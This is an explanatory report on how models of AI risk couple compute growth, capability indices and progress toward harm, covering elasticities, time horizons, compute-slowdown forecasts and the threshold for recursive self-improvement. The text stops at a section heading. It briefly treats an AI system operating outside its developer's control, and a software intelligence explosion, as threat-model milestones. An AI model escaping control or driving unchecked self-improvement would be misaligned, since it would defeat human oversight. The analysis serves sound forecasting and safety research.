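# How compute growth, capability growth and progress through risk scenarios compound in models of AI risk

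## What does it mean for compute, capability and a risk scenario to be coupled?

Models of AI risk describe how AI development could end in serious harm, and how likely or how soon that outcome is. They may be systems of equations, computer simulations, or dated narratives with numbers attached. In some, people lose control of an AI system, and in others, an attacker uses one to cause a catastrophe. Many of these models track the same three quantities over time. Compute is the computing capacity that developers use to train AI models, run experiments and serve users. Capability is what AI systems can do. The third quantity is how far events have moved along the path to harm. It has no standard name in the literature, so we call it "scenario progress".

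Two of these quantities are coupled in a model when one causally affects the level or growth of the other. Modellers disagree about which links exist and how strong they are, so their forecasts can differ enormously. Much of the disagreement is hard to follow because writers use "compounding" for several mechanisms, and because capability and progress through a risk scenario have no natural unit.

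### Compute and effective compute

Compute is the easiest of the three to count. It can be measured as the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, or as the stock of chips a company or country has. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), which models international agreements to pause AI development, counts chips, data centres and electricity together. Each laboratory in it divides this capacity between serving customers, research on stronger AI models and research on safety, so capacity in use for one is unavailable for the others. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) instead divides compute into what is used for training, for experiments, and for running AI models that help with research.

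The parts of compute can grow at different rates. In estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, training compute has grown four to five times a year since 2010, while the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3 times a year. Another estimate is that OpenAI used only a tenth of its 2024 research and development compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments. A model with a single variable for compute therefore rests on the assumption that these parts grow at the same rate.

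Better methods can substitute for more chips. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed for a given level of capability, so it triples when developers learn to reach the same level with a third of the compute. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on its basic measure of text prediction fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 a year. Other estimates of efficiency gains in their survey vary widely. For the main training phase, one estimate is 3 times a year, and another is 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times for the largest. For the whole process, the estimates are 3.5 and 10 times a year.

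Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a training run uses ten times as much compute as an earlier run and its methods are twice as efficient, it has twenty times the effective compute.

### Two measures of capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results on 41 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, into one number. The case for a single number is that models which do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks.

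The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is calculated in a similar way to the scores of some school examinations. Every AI model has a capability value *C*, and every benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope α. The predicted score is an S-shaped (logistic) function of α(*C* − *D*), and Epoch AI fits all the values at once to the table of known scores. Models earn high values by doing well on benchmarks on which other capable models score poorly. Epoch sets the units by convention, and in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2024) has a value of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 a value of 150.

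The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so it makes no sense to call a model at 150 "15% more capable" than one at 130. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that GPT-5 had a value of 2.7 before Epoch changed the scale. Differences between values are more meaningful, but they also depend on the choice of the logistic curve.

The other common measure uses human working time as its unit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that an AI system completes in 50% of attempts. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean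 of the successful times. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task, fits a logistic curve relating success to human time, and reads off the duration at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty, and the AI usually finishes much faster than the human did.

The error bars on time horizons are wide. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. It also found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for work that requires operating a computer by sight. By mid-2026 the best models were too capable for the test suite, which could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) has since updated the measurements, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue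 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that the horizon still greatly overstates the length of tasks AI can handle in real research.

Plotted over time, the ECI is close to a straight line, while the time horizon curves steeply upward. Lewis argues that these are essentially the same trend on different scales, because the logarithm of the time horizon tracks the ECI fairly well. He also points out an awkward consequence of treating capability as proportional to minutes. The step from Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 293 minutes, to its successor, Opus 4.6, with 719 minutes, would be a greater advance than everything in the history of computing up to Opus 4.5.

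Taking logarithms of a capability index helps, but equal steps on the logarithmic scale may not be equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The same systems' capability can grow exponentially on one index but not on another.

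### Three measures of scenario progress

The most concrete measure is a list of milestones. Gan takes two from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of AI development. The first is the Automated Coder, at which AI fully automates coding, and the second is AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. His index runs from 0 at the first milestone to 1 at the second. In his model, going from 0 to 1 takes 18 months at full speed, and the index reaches 0.5 only after about 15 months.

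A model that defines a scenario's milestones as levels of capability implicitly assumes that capability and scenario progress are the same quantity, so the two will move together in the model whether or not they do in the world. With milestones such as an AI system operating outside its developer's control or an attacker holding a working weapon, it remains an open question whether the two move together.

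Alternatively, the modeller can break the scenario into steps, estimate the chance that each succeeds given that the earlier ones did, and multiply these step probabilities. Four steps at 50% each give an overall chance of about 6%. If better AI raises every step to 60%, the overall chance roughly doubles, to 13%. The main weakness is that the probabilities for unprecedented events have to come largely from judgment.

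Accumulated hazard measures risk when harm could happen at any time. The hazard is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet, and the modeller adds it up over time. In Gan's illustration, a hazard of 1% a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12, or about an 11% probability of catastrophe. Unlike a list of capability milestones, cumulative hazard can keep rising while capability stays constant. A pause in Gan's model freezes capability, but the systems already in use remain dangerous, so each month adds some risk.

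### Separate trends, chains and loops

In a model that extrapolates compute, capability and scenario progress as separate trends, the modeller fits a curve to the past values of each and extends it. Each forecast then depends only on the date, not on the other two quantities. If an electricity shortage halved the growth of compute in 2028, the model's capability forecast would stay the same.

In a one-way chain, compute affects capability, and capability affects scenario progress. Only compute now depends directly on the date. Economists would call compute exogenous, meaning its path comes from outside the model, and capability endogenous, meaning the model determines it. The electricity shortage slows compute, and therefore also capability and scenario progress. But later steps don't affect earlier ones, so a surprisingly good AI model in one year has no effect on compute or the speed of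 research in the next.

A closed loop needs at least one effect that feeds back to an earlier cause. In the central loop of Cunningham and colleagues' diagrams, greater algorithmic efficiency makes AI systems more capable, and more capable systems speed up further algorithmic improvement. Cunningham and colleagues draw the rate of improvement and the level of efficiency separately because more capable AI raises the rate first, and the level rises later as improvements accumulate. In a slower loop, more capable systems earn more revenue, which pays for chips and data that raise capability again. Scenario progress can also feed back, for instance if an alarming incident leads governments to restrict compute, which would slow growth.

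Actual models often mix these forms. In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months whatever the laboratory does, so there is no loop through money. There is still a loop through research, because research with the same compute is ten times as fast at the final milestone as at the Automated Coder milestone. Hazard depends on capability, how quickly capability is rising and accumulated safety knowledge, but it does not affect capability.

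If compute and capability have both grown steadily for a decade, two unconnected trend lines, a chain and a weak loop will all fit the record about equally well. Their predictions diverge only once something changes. Evidence of such a change has begun to appear. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models at roughly twice its earlier pace and that faster growth in compute was not the reason.

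### Elasticity and the logarithmic scale

An elasticity expresses the strength of an arrow as the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. In symbols, the elasticity of *Y* with respect to *X* is ∂log *Y* / ∂log *X*. If *Y* = *X*ᵃ, the elasticity equals *a* everywhere, but for most other functions it changes from point to point. Gan sets the elasticity of research speed with respect to research compute at one half, so a laboratory must quadruple its research compute to double its research speed at a given capability.

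Elasticities multiply along a path. Suppose that 1% more compute raises some measure of capability by 0.5%, and that 1% more capability raises an attacker's success rate by 2%. Then 1% more compute raises the success rate by about 1%. Multiplying the elasticities around a closed loop gives the loop strength, which determines whether growth can speed up by itself.

On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the distance from 10 to 100 is the same as the distance from 100 to 1,000. Steady exponential growth appears as a straight line when plotted on this scale against time. When both axes are logarithmic, the slope of a curve is an elasticity.

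Capability has no natural unit, so the elasticity of a single arrow into or out of it depends on the definition of capability. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of the ECI and get an elasticity of about 6.5 with respect to training compute, which means that a doubling of compute goes with a gain of about 4.5 ECI points. If they had defined capability as the square of that exponential, this elasticity would have been about 13, but the elasticity of the arrow out of capability would have halved, so the loop strength would have been the same.

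### Factors that multiply

Suppose that training compute grows 4-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold, round numbers close to the estimates above. Effective compute, the product of the two, then grows 12-fold a year. After three years, compute has risen 64-fold, efficiency 27-fold and effective compute 1,728-fold.

In this example, compute and efficiency don't affect each other. The total would still be 1,728 if compute depended only on construction budgets and efficiency only on researchers' ingenuity. Multiplication alone is therefore not evidence of feedback between them.

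The same three years look quite different in other units. The last column uses the slope of 6.5 ECI points per unit of natural logarithm and follows Cunningham and colleagues' simplifying assumption that compute and efficiency are interchangeable.

| Change over three years | Effective compute | Natural logarithm | ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 64-fold | +4.16 | +27 |
| Efficiency alone | 27-fold | +3.30 | +21 |
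| Both | 1,728-fold | +7.45 | +48 |

Interaction is the part of a joint effect that the separate effects don't account for. Starting from 1 unit of effective compute, growth in compute alone adds 63 units and growth in efficiency alone adds 26, for a sum of 89. Together they add 1,727, so about 95% of the joint gain on this scale is interaction. In natural logarithms, the separate gains are 4.16 and 3.30, which add up to the joint gain (apart from rounding), so the interaction is zero. It is also zero in ECI points.

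Two effects that add in levels can also seem to weaken each other on a logarithmic scale. Suppose two independent sources of danger each add 1 percentage point to the monthly hazard, for a total of 2%. Doubling one raises the total to 3%, or 1.5 times its original level. Doubling both raises it to 4%, or 2 times its original level, which is less than the 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times that would result if the effects multiplied. Effects that multiply in levels add in logarithms, so anyone who calls two effects "additive" or "multiplicative" has to state the scale.

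### Inputs that interact

Some inputs reinforce each other whatever the choice of scale. When effective compute is simply the product of algorithmic efficiency (*A*) and training compute (*T*), methods ten times as efficient raise it tenfold whether the training run is large or small. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme alternative in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, so that better algorithms help only until *A* reaches *T*.

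If compute and efficiency both start at 1, raising efficiency tenfold on its own does not change capability, because compute is still 1. Raising compute tenfold on its own raises capability tenfold, and raising both raises it a hundredfold. No relabelling of the capability axis makes these effects additive, because the same increase in efficiency has no effect when compute is 1 but raises capability tenfold when compute is 10.

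A milder version arises when two processes are both necessary and total compute is the sum of what each uses. If the two use equal compute and a developer makes one ten times as efficient, overall efficiency rises only 1.8-fold, because the other still uses as much compute as before. Making both ten times as efficient raises overall efficiency tenfold, more than the roughly 3.3-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Modellers call such inputs complements, and the scarce one a bottleneck. Inputs can also be substitutes, where having more of one makes the other less valuable.

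The effect of compute can depend heavily on efficiency, and vice versa, even when both follow paths set outside the model, with no feedback loop between them.

### Feedback that raises the growth rate

If AI systems speed up the search for better methods in the example with 4-fold and 3-fold growth, efficiency might grow 3-fold in the first year, 4-fold in the second and 5-fold in the third, while compute still grows 4-fold each year. After three years, efficiency would be 60 times higher instead of 27 times. Effective compute would be 3,840 times higher, a little over twice the earlier figure, and the gap would widen with every further year of rising rates. On a logarithmic plot, effective compute would curve upwards instead of following the straight line of the original example.

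The bend suggests feedback from AI but does not prove it, because a company that hired researchers at an ever faster rate could produce the same curve without AI's help. Feedback also doesn't always produce a bend. A savings account earns interest on past interest, yet its balance grows at a constant percentage rate. Growth from weaker feedback fades unless something outside the loop sustains it.

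People disagree about what counts as "recursive self-improvement", the usual name for AI that helps to build better AI. In a METR research note, Cunningham and colleagues find that some people apply the term to any feedback from capability to further improvement. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves itself without human help. Cunningham and colleagues therefore avoid it as a technical term. They ask how strong the feedback is, and whether it is enough for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning growth that keeps speeding up while all outside inputs stay constant.

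## How does more compute become more capability?

A developer with more compute can train a larger model with its existing methods, or run more experiments to find better methods that improve every later training run. The second route takes longer and seems to use most of OpenAI's research compute. Both routes raise capability by increasing effective compute. Cunningham and colleagues regard the link between effective compute and capability as the best-measured part of their model, but recent experiments cast doubt on an assumption behind the measurement.

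### From effective compute to index points

The usual formula makes capability depend only on the product *A* × *T*, where *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *T* is training compute. Epoch AI's February 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains the idea with a graph of capability against the logarithm of training compute. With fixed methods, the graph is a rising line. Better methods shift the line left, because the same capability takes less compute.

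Compute and efficiency are interchangeable in this way only if the old and new lines are parallel, meaning that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one.

The elasticity of 6.5 from the previous section, with capability defined as the exponential of the ECI, turns the formula into

ECI = 6.5 × ln(*A* × *T*) + constant.

A tenfold rise in effective compute raises its natural logarithm by 2.30, which adds about 15 points to the index. The 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 corresponds to a 22-fold rise in effective compute.

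Past growth provides a rough check on the formula. If training compute grows 4- to 5-fold a year and efficiency grows 3-fold, effective compute grows 12- to 15-fold, and the formula predicts that Epoch AI's index will rise 16 to 18 points a year. The index has risen roughly 14 to 15 points a year since 2024, slightly less than the formula predicts.

But the near match depends on the efficiency figure. The 3-fold estimate covers only the main training phase. With the 10-fold estimate for the whole process and compute growing 4.5-fold, the formula gives 25 index points a year, far more than the record shows. Epoch AI's essay gives that 10-fold estimate an 80% range of 2- to 50-fold.

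### Why steady trends cannot separate compute from algorithms

Part of the problem is that Cunningham and colleagues estimate the slope by regressing the index on training compute across many models. Models trained with more compute tend to be newer and to use better methods, so the slope probably includes some of the gains from those methods. Applying the same slope to efficiency growth then counts those gains twice.

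More data of the same kind would not help separate the effects of compute and efficiency. If the logarithms of both have risen along straight lines since 2019, any weighted sum of them is also a straight line. An analyst can therefore give compute more weight, assume efficiency grows more slowly, and get exactly the same fit. The table shows this trade-off for an index that rises 14.5 points a year while training compute grows 4.5-fold.

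| Index points per unit of ln(effective compute) | Points a year from compute | Points a year from efficiency | Efficiency growth needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6 | 14.5 | 0 | none |
| 6.5 | 9.8 | 4.7 | 2.1-fold a year |
| 4.5 | 6.8 | 7.7 | 5.6-fold a year |
| 3.0 | 4.5 | 10.0 | 28-fold a year |

All four rows describe the same past, but they imply different futures if training compute stops growing while efficiency keeps improving at the same pace. The index would then stay flat in the first row and rise by 10 points a year in the last.

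Comparing models that share their methods but differ in compute can isolate the effect of compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison within three families of Meta's Llama models, using the capability scores that Epoch AI later rescaled to make the ECI. Capability rose by an average of 0.168 units for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. That is about 4 to 5 ECI points, well below 6.5.

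They then attributed any capability growth that compute could not explain to efficiency. At constant compute, frontier capability would still have risen by about 0.3 units a year, which implies that the compute needed for a given capability fell about 6-fold a year. Because efficiency is calculated as the remainder, the contributions of compute and efficiency must add up to roughly the observed total of 0.55 units a year, so this match is not evidence for the model.

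The estimates also differ by family. The slopes for the first two, 0.18 and 0.20, imply efficiency growth of about 5-fold and 4-fold a year. For Llama 3.1 the slope is only 0.12, which raises the estimate to 20-fold. Ho and colleagues distrust this figure but found no strong reason to drop it, so their full range runs from 1-fold (no improvement) to 50-fold.

### Estimates from 2026

Newer work has not narrowed the range much. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists three published figures that all have the compute requirement halving every six to eight months. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because one is an avowed guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and another comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 3-fold figure. That paper treats efficiency as a function of the date alone,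 as if every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. According to Epoch AI's essay, whose author also led the paper, correcting this could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times slower.

The essay also suggests that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. In distillation, for example, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Estimates of algorithmic progress usually leave out the compute that went into the teacher, so the small model looks extraordinarily efficient.

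Compute is no longer easy to track either. Cunningham and colleagues found little data on the training compute of models released since 2024. According to Epoch AI's essay, capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. If that is right, the formula can still match the recorded gain by attributing all of it to efficiency, since 10-fold efficiency growth with no growth in compute gives 15 points a year.

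Chip supply is better documented, and it was still growing fast in late 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the TPUs (Google's AI chips) that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100s. But not all of these chips are used for training, so shipments are a poor guide to the size of training runs.

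### A model in which compute also drives algorithms

So far, efficiency has followed its own path. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make it depend on the compute that laboratories spend on experiments. Their measure of capability is METR's 50% time horizon, here written *H*. The model has two equations:

*H* = *F*(*A* × *T*)

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

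The first is the product formula again, with *F* unspecified. The second comes from the economist Charles Jones's model of how research produces ideas. In it, *E* is experimental compute, the exponent λ sets how much extra experiments speed up discovery, and β sets how much harder further improvement becomes as methods get better.

Taking logarithms of the first equation and differentiating gives

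growth of *H* = γ × (growth of *T* + growth of *A*),

where γ is the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to effective compute. Dividing the second equation by *A* shows that the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to *E*^λ / *A*^β. It can only stay constant if the top and bottom of this fraction grow at the same rate, which requires

growth of *A* = (λ/β) × growth of *E*.

Faster growth in efficiency would enlarge the bottom of the fraction and slow itself down, and slower growth would speed itself up. With experimental compute growing as fast as it does now, Whitfill and colleagues calculate that half of any gap closes within months. If training and experimental compute both grow at the rate *g*, the two results combine into

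growth of *H* = γ × (1 + λ/β) × *g*.

The growth of the time horizon is therefore proportional to the growth of compute, and halving one halves the other.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45, so a tenfold rise in effective compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. They take a λ/β of about 0.95 from a study of OpenAI that counts researchers as well as compute. If staff and compute grow at the same rate, each percentage point of compute growth adds about 0.45 points to the growth of the time horizon through larger training runs and 0.43 through better methods. The total, about 0.88, is not far from OpenAI's record for 2018–2025, when its compute and its models' time horizons grew at nearly the same rate.

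Proportionality holds only if γ stays constant as compute grows, that is, if *F* is a power law. Within the model, steady past growth in both compute and time horizons implies that γ was constant. Whitfill and colleagues also tested this by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, inferring many of the time horizons from benchmark scores. After allowing each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level, a single slope explained 91% of the variation over about four orders of magnitude of compute.

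Correcting for Meta's use of the same amount of text to train its small and large models raised this to 95%. A curve that flattens at the top fitted slightly better, at 97%, so returns to compute may be diminishing. The value of γ also depends on which models are included. Ho and colleagues' conversion from capability to time horizon gives a γ of 0.62 for their three model families together, but 0.44 for Llama 3.1 alone.

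### What a compute slowdown would do

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, in which growth stays near its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. In their forecast, this slowdown delays AI systems with a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay for the same horizon is seven years.

More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens during the slow period. Diminishing returns add to the delay. A one-week time horizon at 50% reliability arrives two years late in the main forecast, and seven years late if the curve flattens as the test suggested it might. These forecasts assume an initial doubling time of about seven months, the average since 2019. Time horizons have grown faster since 2024, so AI may pass more milestones before any slowdown begins, and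 the delays could be shorter.

As in the index calculation, the record up to 2025 could have looked the same if efficiency had risen for reasons unrelated to compute. The prediction that time-horizon growth would fall by half therefore comes from the second equation, not from the record.

That equation also rules out a software-only explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software ever faster on a fixed stock of chips. It has no term for research labour, whether human or AI. With *E* constant, the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to *A*^(−β), so each improvement slows the next and the growth rate falls towards zero. Whitfill and colleagues say that their forecasts hold only while compute, not labour, limits research.

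In a second version, which includes human researchers, OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year regardless of compute, and halving compute growth reduces time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Neither version includes AI systems that do research, so both are, in the terms of the previous section, one-way chains from compute to capability.

### Algorithmic gains that depend on scale

The product formula fails if better methods save proportionally more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training small language models with old and new methods. For each improvement, they measured how many times as much compute the older method needed to reach the same accuracy.

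Most of the tested changes to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, improved its efficiency by less than a factor of two. The gains also did not fully multiply. Together, the changes made a modern Transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network that was common before it, but multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7.

By contrast, the change from LSTMs to Transformers reduced the compute needed by a larger factor at higher levels of accuracy. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. On the graph of capability against compute, the Transformer line is therefore steeper than the LSTM line.

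Gundlach and colleagues extended the lines to the compute of a large 2023 training run and estimated that this one change gave a 352-fold gain. A better balance between model size and training data, which also matters more at large scale, gave a further 3.7-fold gain. Together, the two account for 88%, on a logarithmic scale, of the 3,360-fold gain from all the changes they counted. That total is equivalent to about 2.1-fold a year over 2012–2023. For training runs of about 10¹⁶ operations, which are tiny by current standards, progress over a decade may have been only 20-fold.

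*Algorithmic progress in language models* had looked for changes of slope in historical data and judged them negligible. The new experiments test this more directly by varying method and compute separately, but their largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters. Epoch AI objects in its essay that the conclusion relies on extending the measured lines by about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two scale-dependent changes still have a majority share if the difference in slope is 25% larger or smaller. They concede that more careful tuning of LSTMs might shrink the gap, and they ran no experiments on training data or on the later training that produces reasoning models.

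If they are right, measured efficiency can rise without any new idea, because developers use an existing design in larger runs. The measured rate also depends on which design is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger models with a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers.

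### What scale dependence does to the calculation

The index formula gives a rise of 17 points a year when compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold. If efficiency improves independently of compute, halving the growth rate of compute lowers this to 12 points, and stopping compute growth lowers it to 7. If the whole 3-fold gain instead comes from using existing designs at larger scale, halving compute growth halves the total to 8.5 points, and the index stops rising when compute is constant.

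Whitfill and colleagues' model also predicts a halving, but it does so because slower growth in experiments yields fewer discoveries. In Gundlach and colleagues' account, the cause is that existing discoveries stop gaining value when training runs stop growing. The two effects can operate together, because a method that helps mainly at large scale may look unimpressive in a small experiment, and a laboratory short of compute might never notice it.

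Complete dependence on scale is an extreme case. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer was already about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM at the training scale of 2017, so a new design can bring a large jump even at constant compute. For Transformers, their lines for early and modern versions are almost parallel, and Whitfill and colleagues found similar slopes for Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The product formula may therefore work reasonably well between major design changes but be inaccurate across them.

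Past research may also be a poor guide to research under a compute limit. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers found methods suited to large runs because they were scaling up and had little reason to look for others. If compute stopped growing, researchers, or AI systems working for them, might turn to methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

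## How strong must the feedback from capability be before growth speeds up by itself?

The models in the previous section leave out feedback from capability, which can act through the research that AI does and the money it brings in for more compute. Both already operate to some degree, but growth speeds up by itself only if the feedback is strong enough.

### AI that does research

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the research route as a growing workforce. As AI systems get better and faster at research, a laboratory effectively gains more researchers. This larger workforce builds better systems, which enlarge it further. The route needs no new chips, because more efficient software lets the same chips do the work of more researchers.

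*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separately models two ways AI can get better at AI research. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform, and efficiency is the research output per unit of compute on those tasks. Gains in efficiency are therefore like adding more automated researchers. A model that merges the two implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. If that is implausible, as the paper claims, then more copies of an AI cannot make up for missing skills, and feedback through AI research may stay weak until AI can do the tasks that currently slow research down.

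### AI that pays for compute

Anthropic's accounts show how fast the money route can grow. Its revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) puts third-quarter revenue at about $17 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI, although the two companies calculate revenue differently. Both had grown by nearly half in three months.

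Such growth can also stall. OpenAI ended November 2026 with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, unchanged from two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Blake's *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (2026) reports that this figure replaces an earlier one of about $70 billion, partly because of different accounting.

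Much of the money goes into compute. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least 66% of the $8.95 billion paid for training, research and internal use. Most of Anthropic's compute spending therefore helps to improve its models, which completes the feedback loop.

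The loop is slow because Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. It must have ordered its spring 2026 capacity between late 2024 and spring 2025, when its revenue was at most about $1 billion per half-year. Revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, and the company links this rise to the delay. A research team, by contrast, can use a better model as soon as the laboratory has one.

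Future compute also depends on commitments made well before the revenue to pay for them exists. Daily Sabah puts Anthropic's commitments at more than $500 billion over a decade, and Tom's Hardware counts roughly $800 billion in contracts. The five largest contracts would cost an average of about $103 billion a year once delivered, while Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter pace is about $68 billion a year. Anthropic cannot cancel many portions of these agreements, so it will have to pay much of this money even if capability improves less than expected.

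Investors cover the gap between revenue and spending, and their expectations can drive compute growth even if capability does not change. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), so it spent about two dollars for every dollar it earned. Amazon and Google both sell compute to Anthropic and own large stakes in it.

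*Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) models what happens when investors' optimism about AI ends. If valuations fall before the capital stock passes a threshold, the economy returns to its earlier, low level of capital, but if they fall later, the installed capital remains. A model that ties compute only to current revenue leaves out both cases.

More money does not always buy more compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. The feedback loop through the whole economy, rather than through one company's budget, looks weak so far. They also cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

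### The threshold condition

Cunningham and colleagues start with the research route and hold compute fixed, partly because they expect the economic loops to be slower. They ask how much faster algorithmic efficiency (*A*) improves when it is 1% higher.

The answer depends partly on how past discoveries directly affect the next ones. In the Jones equation from the previous section, this effect is represented by 1 − β, the elasticity of the pace of improvement with respect to efficiency. This elasticity is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, because ideas get harder to find.

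The rest of the effect passes through capability in three steps:

- 1% more efficiency raises capability by *c*%.
- 1% more capability raises research effort by *u*%. Research effort here combines human researchers, AI researchers and experiments into one quantity.
- 1% more research effort raises the pace of improvement by λ%.

Elasticities multiply along a path, so this path contributes λ × *u* × *c*. When several paths lead from the same cause to the same effect, their contributions add. The total elasticity is therefore

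(1 − β) + λ × *u* × *c*.

The growth rate of efficiency is the pace of improvement divided by the level already reached. If the total elasticity is 1, a 1% higher level comes with a 1% higher pace, so the growth rate stays the same. If it is below 1, the pace rises by a smaller percentage than the level, and the growth rate falls toward zero. If it is above 1, the pace rises by a larger percentage than the level, and growth accelerates without any increase in human staff or compute.

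| Total elasticity | Growth rate after a 10-fold rise in efficiency | After a 1,000-fold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.63 times the initial rate | 0.25 times |
| 1.0 | unchanged | unchanged |
| 1.2 | 1.6 times | 4 times |

If efficiency starts by tripling every year and the elasticity stays at 1.2, efficiency becomes infinite in the equations after about four and a half years. With an elasticity of 1.02, this takes about 45 years, so crossing the threshold by a small margin changes little for a long time. Nothing real becomes infinite, so some elasticity has to fall before then.

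A rearrangement makes the condition easier to measure. The total exceeds 1 when λ × *u* × *c* exceeds β, or, after dividing by β, when

(λ/β) × *u* × *c* > 1.

The ratio λ/β is the return to research, the percentage by which 1% more research effort eventually raises efficiency. It already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, so the left-hand side is the product of the long-run elasticities around the loop. We call this product "loop strength" below. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) arrives at a similar ratio, of the strength of the feedback to the rate at which further progress gets harder. In that model too, the ratio can pass 1 at any level of capability, so the threshold is not tied to a particular AI system.

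Once AI does all the research, the condition is simply that the return to research exceeds 1. This is because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so research effort rises in proportion to efficiency. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the research organisation Forethought estimated that software efficiency doubles about every six months, probably faster than research effort has been growing, which would put the return above 1. Fixed compute limits experiments and each new model takes months to train, but Forethought judged that more efficient experiments and training runs might overcome both obstacles.

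### Putting numbers into the condition

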